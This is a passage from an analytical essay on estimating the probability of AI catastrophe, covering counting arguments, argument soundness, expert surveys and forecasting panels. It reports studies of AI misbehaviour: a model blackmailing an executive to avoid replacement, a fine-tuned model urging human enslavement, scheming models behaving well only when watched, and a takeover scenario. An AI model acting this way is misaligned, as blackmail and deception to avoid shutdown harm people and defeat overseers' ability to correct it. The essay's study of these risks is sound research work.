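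Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that an AI's desires might be random and works out which choices would then become more likely. He finds that the AI would be biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), disputes even that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) He finds no general bias toward survival or resources. An agent that likes having further choices might even play Russian roulette, if each round it survives brings another decision and the safe option ends the game. He adds that a choice can become more likely and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it.

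Tarsney defends a more limited version of the idea. He proves that some forms of power are convergent goals for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, because an agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants to prevent the few bad ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants to make the few good ones likelier. This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore a much better reason to worry about a single system that could overpower everyone than about many systems that keep one another in check. In both cases, it applies only if training leaves a system with goals that don't rule out taking power from people.

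### Counting the goals that fit the training data

The *counting argument* is meant to show that training will probably produce bad goals. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it performs well on their data. Many goals could lead to the same good performance, but people would be happy with only a few of them, so a bad goal is more likely. Carlsmith used a version of this argument to explain why a model might *scheme*, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that behaves well for acceptable reasons needs a fairly specific goal.

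Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. Nearly all the functions that fit a network's training data give nonsense on new data, so by the same reasoning networks should almost never learn anything general. Yet they do. In one of the paper's examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that would get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

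Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of these useless networks by rewarding failure on new data. The networks were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so the counting argument is wrong to treat every possibility as equally likely, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of indifference*.

"Equally likely" can also mean several things. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Somebody draws a random line across a circle, and we ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer depends on how they choose the line. It is 1/3 if they choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and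 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of goals that are bad depends on how people divide up the possible goals, and that division may have nothing to do with how training works.

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, several defenders reply that they never meant to count all goals equally. They weight each possibility by how readily training would find it, which usually favors simple ones. This weighting correctly predicts that networks learn addition, and the defenders think it still makes bad goals far more likely than good ones. Another commenter points out that testers can catch a network that has only memorized its examples by giving it new ones, but a capable schemer will answer those correctly too, whatever its goal, as long as it believes people are watching.

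That is the best reply, but it assumes a model that can already plan and deceive, and the result depends on weights that nobody has measured. In the LessWrong post's comparison from biology, most of the possible sets of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, but natural selection regularly produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that is as reliable at producing AI systems that don't kill people. The post still treats counting as some evidence, which seems right. It is a reason not to assume that good goals will appear by themselves, but it can't support a figure like 95%.

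Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming only leaves readers with whatever they would believe without it, so getting down to 0.1% takes evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, saying that networks tend toward shallow computations and outputs that change gradually, whereas scheming requires long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behavior. But later in 2024 companies began selling models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which weakens the point about shallow computations.

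### Why training might give developers control

The best-known argument for low risk is that AI systems should be easier to get right than children, because developers have more control than parents do. Developers choose all of a system's training data, decide what to reward, and adjust its parameters directly. They can test it in millions of situations, restore a saved copy and try again. Parents' methods are much cruder, yet most people turn out tolerably well. *AI is easy to control*, an essay by Pope and Belrose, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

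A small experiment shows how this can work. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. But the researchers could see what had gone wrong, and their agent had no incentive to hide it.

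In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that even if there is an easy technical way to control AI, competition and failures of coordination could still lead to an AI takeover, because everyone would have to use it. He also argues that nearly all of Pope and Belrose's argument would have to be discarded if developers trained future AI systems differently. In addition, developers can read every parameter in a network without knowing what the network is trying to do, and they can reward only behavior that they are able to judge.

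Experiments on language models have since given both sides some support. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes recommending that humans be enslaved, while the original model gave no such answers. Training had changed the model's apparent motives very effectively, as Pope and Belrose would expect, but nobody had asked for that change.

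In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Thorstad was reassured when he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumors to speed up cancer research and it refused on moral grounds. The blackmail result is a problem for that reassurance, because a model can give good moral reasons in conversation and act differently under pressure. However, the scenario was contrived and left the model few other options, so the 96% isn't an estimate of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

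Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert behavior (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also noticed more often that it was being tested, and they showed that this awareness accounts for part of the improvement. Near-certainty on either side is hard to reconcile with these results, because training can change motives a lot and developers still can't always tell which motives they have produced.

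### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Someone who accepts a causal argument should still ask how likely it is to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with A true or with A false, and these cases don't overlap, so:

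P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) = P(X|A) × P(A), and the other term splits in the same way. This gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the conclusion of an argument is that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. A reader thinks the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it weren't. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001%, to the reader's estimate. The possibility that it is unsound contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. The total is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the argument's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

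The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 99% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 0.001% | 0.00011% |
| 10% | 99% | 5% | 9.95% |
| 99.9999% | 99% | 5% | 99.05% |
| 99.9999% | 80% | 5% | 81% |

The formula hardly changes a middling estimate, but it lowers near-certain estimates and raises tiny ones. An estimate of 99.9999% gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Allowing a 1% chance that the argument is unsound raises that to about one in 105. Anyone who claims 99.9999% therefore has to be extraordinarily sure of the argument itself, and so does anyone who claims 0.0001%, unless they have other reasons to think the risk is tiny.

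If the argument is unsound, its conclusion could still be true, and those other reasons determine the risk. This estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the other inputs, because lowering it from 5% to 0.001% in the table removes nearly all of the increase. Choosing 5% just because it sounds modest is the mistake titotal described in the Yellowstone example. The figure should be what the person would believe from past cases and other arguments after discovering that this one had failed.

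Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields to estimate how often careful arguments fail. An estimated 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every medical journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

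Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis put the risk from one type of exotic matter at the collider in Brookhaven, New York, below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. Five years after the collider started up, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the observer-selection effect. Their corrected calculation, which covered accelerators in general, gave a lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

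*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No argument about physics is that reliable. The published safety case, which Mangano co-wrote, is better than his number because it uses three arguments in sequence. The first is that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge. Charged black holes created by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, so the planet's survival would show that they are harmless. If that reasoning also fails, the long lives of certain dense stars rule out black holes that would consume the Earth quickly. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million.

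Causal arguments about AI are much less secure than these. Ord and colleagues recommend separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are correct. For the power-seeking theorem, the theory treats AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, and the model assumes that every arrangement of their goals is equally likely. Someone who gives the first assumption 80%, the second 70%, and the mathematics 99% would put the chance that the argument is sound at 55%. These percentages are invented, but the objections to both assumptions make 99% hard to defend for the whole argument.

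### Why detail persuades

Psychological experiments give another reason for caution. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report a study of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%. The second group's was 0.47%, over three times as high, even though its more detailed scenario was only one of the ways relations could break down.

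The *conjunction fallacy* is the error of judging a claim more probable when a detail is added to it. In its most famous demonstration, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Adding a detail can never make a claim more probable, but it can make a story more coherent, and people tend to judge probability by how well the story fits.

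A scenario in which an AI system bribes a laboratory technician to release a virus may seem more believable than the bare claim that AI will kill most people. The same is true of reassuring stories. "A near miss in 2028 frightens governments into a lasting treaty" sounds more convincing than "governments agree on a lasting treaty", although it is less likely.

Listing the ways something could happen can also make it seem more likely, an effect called *unpacking*. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. A reader who has just seen a list of ways AI could kill everyone will probably give a higher total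 probability of extinction than one who was asked only about extinction.

The higher total may be the more accurate one, because a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the complete diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. People probably make the same mistake with the unlisted stories that worried Dung, underestimating their probability whether they end in catastrophe or survival. An estimator can reduce the bias by describing both outcomes in equal detail.

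### When extreme confidence is reasonable

Because each added detail lowers a story's probability, a forecaster can be more confident about an outcome than about any particular route to it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to an ice cube in hot water. We can know that the ice will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will go. Likewise, an amateur playing the best chess program can be almost certain of losing, even though they can't predict its moves. On this view, a forecaster's inability to say how an AI would cause extinction is no objection to the forecast.

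The logic is correct, but both examples rely on theories that people have tested many times. Physicists have measured how heat flows, and chess programs have routinely beaten amateurs. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no comparable theory that data could refute. The chess comparison also assumes that the program is playing against you. Whether a superhuman AI would be humanity's opponent depends on its goals, and the evidence that training will produce hostile or indifferent goals is much weaker than the evidence that strong chess programs win. A defender of the argument can therefore reasonably be more confident that such an opponent would beat us than that we will create one.

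Confident forecasts of safety face the same requirement. Ord and colleagues accept that very small probabilities can be accurate, as they are in lotteries. A lottery's organizers know exactly how the draw works. Similarly, people can be nearly certain that a pocket calculator won't take over the world because they understand everything it can do. They don't understand future AI systems that well, or even the largest current ones. Without a well-tested theory, a causal argument can justify raising or lowering an estimate substantially, but not a probability as extreme as one in a million or 99.9999%.

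### When informed people disagree

When other people reject an argument, that is evidence that it may be unsound. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and have been equally careful, neither has any reason to favor their own answer, and both should become much less confident. Other philosophers reply that the evidence itself still matters, so if one friend reasoned correctly, that reasoning still supports their answer despite the other's mistake.

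People who disagree about AI rarely have the same information or have thought about it for equally long. Gowers took up the question of extinction partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about it than about climate change. He describes the debate as having layers, in which the first arguments that come to mind have standard replies, which have replies of their own. He realized his objections had mostly belonged to the first layer. Someone in that position has good reason to shift their view a long way toward that of people who know the later layers, at least until they have caught up, but less reason if they know the other side's best reply and can say exactly what is wrong with it.

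The soundness formula shows how much informed disagreement can change an estimate, even when someone doesn't simply average their view with their critics'. Suppose the reader who gave the one-in-a-million argument a 99% chance of being sound learns that many well-informed people have studied it and rejected it, and can't explain why those people would be wrong. If the reader lowers the chance that it is sound to 70%, and still puts the risk at 5% if it isn't, their overall estimate rises from 0.05% to 1.5%. Similarly, suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 99% if their argument is sound and 20% if it isn't. Lowering the chance that it is sound from 90% to 50% reduces their overall estimate from about 91% to just under 60%.

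People shouldn't change their estimates again because of disagreement they already knew about, which is one reason Carlsmith changed his only somewhat after the superforecasters reported. The number of people on each side can also mislead. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who offers 5% as a rough guess about some new danger. Colleagues who read the figure choose similar ones, others defer to these apparently independent experts, and 5% becomes the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the consensus instead. Before moving toward a group's estimate, it's worth finding out how many of its members worked through the argument themselves, and which step the others would defend if someone challenged it.

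## What expert panels, forecasters and AI forecasters say

Someone who doesn't trust any single argument can ask many people for a probability and combine their answers. Since 2022, researchers have put questions about AI catastrophe to superforecasters, specialists, thousands of published AI researchers and, more recently, AI models. The median answers differ widely. Much of the difference comes from which event, deadline and participants the researchers chose, so it helps to know how they got each number.

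### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

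Experts and superforecasters did not converge on the risk of human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

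The superforecasters' figure depends heavily on the word "extinction", which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Several teams argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI system to kill everyone in deserts, in jungles and on remote islands, and that it would have little reason to try. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction. The tournament's extinction question also didn't cover an AI that takes control and leaves people alive, and the argument about remote places doesn't apply to that case.

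Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, but this may be because of how the debate was run rather than because debate can't settle the matter. Participants said they had to argue in slow comment threads, often over hastily written notes, and one superforecaster complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

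Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers used a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also predicted what the other participants would say, and won money for accuracy. Those who did well at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, but nobody has shown that they are over such long periods. The superforecasters also did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

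### The 2026 expert panel and the AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every few weeks or months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

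They also answered assuming each of two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a nearly identical question to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median of four models' forecasts. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

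| Median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's 2% estimate for 2050 depends on how likely its members thought rapid progress was. If progress could only be slow or rapid, an overall 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The figures for 2030 imply almost the same chance, 24%. This is rough because progress could fall between the two scenarios and medians needn't combine the way one person's probabilities do. By the same calculation, a reader who accepts the panel's view of the danger in each scenario, but now thinks rapid progress is 75% likely, would get an overall risk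 of 4%.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into protecting themselves before anything killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

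The 2050 figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is three times the panel's. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the lowest was slightly below the median expert's. The models come from only two companies, which makes them less independent than four forecasters chosen from different places. *AIRO* describes weekly runs in which each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. Any of the models could find the panel's results or a well-known person's p(doom) this way, so AIRO and human forecasts shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence when they agree.

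### What AI researchers answer

The largest survey with published risk figures is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its organizers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. In one version of the main risk question, they asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

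This 5% and the panel's 2% are compatible, because the researchers' question has no deadline and includes futures in which people stay alive but permanently lose their power. The same person could consistently give 2% to mass death by 2050 and 5%, or even 30%, to the researchers' question.

The same organizers surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and Todd cites their forecasts about AI and mathematics, which turned out to be far too slow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. That doesn't mean that more than half think catastrophe is likely. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% could want to slow down because 2% is too high, and another might be worried about jobs or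 misinformation.

### Who chooses to answer

Several groups have answered the researchers' question, or one close to it.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 (by 2100) | 25% | 34% |
| Audience of a public event on the subject at Harvard | 40–60% | 50.5% |

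*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) acknowledges that people who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are unlikely to be typical. The figures in the table are from before the event began, so the speakers hadn't influenced them. The organizers had also changed the question's wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank, and asked over two years later, so self-selection isn't the whole explanation.

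The summit's attendees lead organizations that work on AI safety and existential risk, or are well known for thinking about these subjects. They know the arguments better than almost anyone, but people who found the arguments weak mostly chose other careers. The same problem affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore have existed before they learned anything about AI.

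The survey of researchers has a better sample, but about 85% of those invited didn't take part. Suppose people who would answer below 5% were half as likely to reply as everyone else. If they made up half of the respondents, they would be two-thirds of the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by one of the survey's organizers, gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received about $50, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and worry about AI can't have drawn many of them to the survey. Their answers may still be inaccurate, because they had thought about the question least.

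Self-selection can't explain the answers of AI models, but those answers aren't independent of one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 models with no access to the web. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk attributes the models' agreement to their having learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, which is more plausible than their all having found the right answer. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. The 241 answers therefore can't be counted as 241 separate opinions, and the number of independent ones might be closer to one.

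Kauk found a pattern that copying doesn't obviously explain. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Perhaps more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, or their developers trained them on different text, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How the question is put

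In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of the chance of human extinction depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, as AI Impacts confirms from the tournament's report.

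The organizers changed the examples and the format together, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. People asked for a percentage may assume that reasonable answers lie between 1 and 99, and reading about lightning first may lead people to give a lower probability. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised everyone and that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If a change of format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a 3% risk would become 0.03%.

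AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the public did answer 5% when asked for a percentage, which weakens this argument. AI Impacts' other points are stronger. Researchers have seen the effect only once, and there's no reason to assume that "1 in 15 million" is what people really believe and 5% is the distortion. The sensible conclusion is that many members of the public had no stable probability to report. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers, with the two changes made separately, would settle a lot and cost little.

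Researchers are sensitive to wording too. In 2023, a randomly chosen half of the respondents answered two other versions of the question. One limited the outcome to the next 100 years and had the same median, 5%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be lower, but the median was 10%. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters who thought about an invasion of Poland.

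The word "catastrophe" can also make very different claims sound alike. *New paper*, a forum post, summarizes a 2026 study in which 272 AI experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of those risks, the experts judged the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years to be more than 10%. The study's definition of "catastrophic" helps explain why these estimates are so much higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. It included any outcome that killed more than a million people or caused over $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

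Even organizations that specialize in asking careful questions can misreport the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute once stated that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. In its announcement of AIRO, the institute also attributed to Dario Amodei an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he mentioned neither extinction nor a date.

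### Very small probabilities

Tournament superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Their records can't show whether they can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of many unrelated events, and a critic suspects that the true chance is 1%. If none of the first 38 events happens, the critic has learned very little, because this would occur 68% of the time even if the true chance were 1%. A true chance of 1% would start to look doubtful only after about 300 events had all failed to happen, since the probability of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testing a forecast of one in a million would take far more questions than anyone has ever asked.

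Forecasting contests also give people little reason to get small probabilities right. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a wrong forecast costs the square of its error:

average penalty = (forecast − true chance)²

A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only 0.009², or about 0.00008. One who says 40% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, over 120 times as much. A forecaster can therefore win a contest while making tenfold errors on every rare event. In the same comment, the institute's employee acknowledged that researchers have barely studied forecasts of low probabilities and said the institute had started a project on them.

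This weakness also affects people who say 5%. Nobody has checked whether events that AI researchers give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time or 0.05% of the time. But people claim more precise knowledge when they give a lower probability, so poor calibration at the bottom of the scale is a bigger problem for someone who says one in a million.

### Median or mean

The researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the same 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. In a simple example, 51 people say 1% and 49 say 50%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 25%. If two people change their answers from 1% to 50%, the median rises to 50%, while the mean rises only to 26%.

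A reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. It counts the alarmed minority in proportion to its size, whereas the median would be the same if everyone above it had said 99%. But a few people who write "50%" to express complete ignorance can raise the mean a lot. If a tenth of respondents do this, they add five percentage points. No formula can distinguish them from respondents who have studied the matter and believe 50%.

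Choosing the median or the mean makes little difference when the forecasts are close together. AIRO's median of 6% across four models is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two add up to 12%. Adding the lowest and highest forecasts to that 12% and dividing by four gives a mean of 5.25%.

Neither number shows how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from the uncertainty each expert expresses. An honest report of the survey of researchers would give the median, the mean and the range from 0% to 70% together. Anyone who cites only 5% or only 16% has probably chosen the number that suits their argument.

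### What a good short-range record is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. These questions covered topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters' famous record of beating experts on geopolitics gives no general reason to prefer their view of AI to that of specialists.

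Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. For someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress, this result favors the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, which is modest evidence from a single question.

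Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, has compared more recent forecasts with what happened. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected a lower figure, but models had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI could already do so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

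The biggest miss was in mathematical research. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems worth $1 million each, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

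These errors are all in the same direction, but they are less damning than they look because they aren't independent. Todd says that AI progress sped up around 2024 and that in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Everybody who expected a return to the old trend was then wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue because of that one misjudgment. Among the people Todd scored, it was mostly just the leaders of AI companies who were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests assuming that what they predict within six months will take six to 18 months.

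AI forecasters have a short but impressive record. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind. AIRO therefore deserves more attention than Kauk's 241 quick answers, because its models do research and belong to a group whose forecasting skill has been tested.

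But skill at answering benchmark questions may not extend to forecasting AI catastrophe. Benchmark questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored, while AIRO's most-quoted figure is for 2050. The best AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, as everyone else has. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

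AI models are also weaker at estimating conditional probabilities. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the specialists Alexander consulted believed that the models were still behind top superforecasters. AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. If AI capabilities in six months are near the high end of each model's forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, though that factor deserves less confidence than the main forecast.

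### Underestimated progress and underestimated risk

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger from it, and their own conditional estimates give some idea of by how much. After the tournament, many of the participants answered a further question that told them to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters among them raised their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Similarly, LEAP's experts go from 2% to 5% by 2050 when they assume rapid progress. Correcting these groups' forecasts of progress would therefore multiply their estimates by between two and a half and four and a half. That is a substantial increase, but the superforecasters' estimate would still be far below Soares's.

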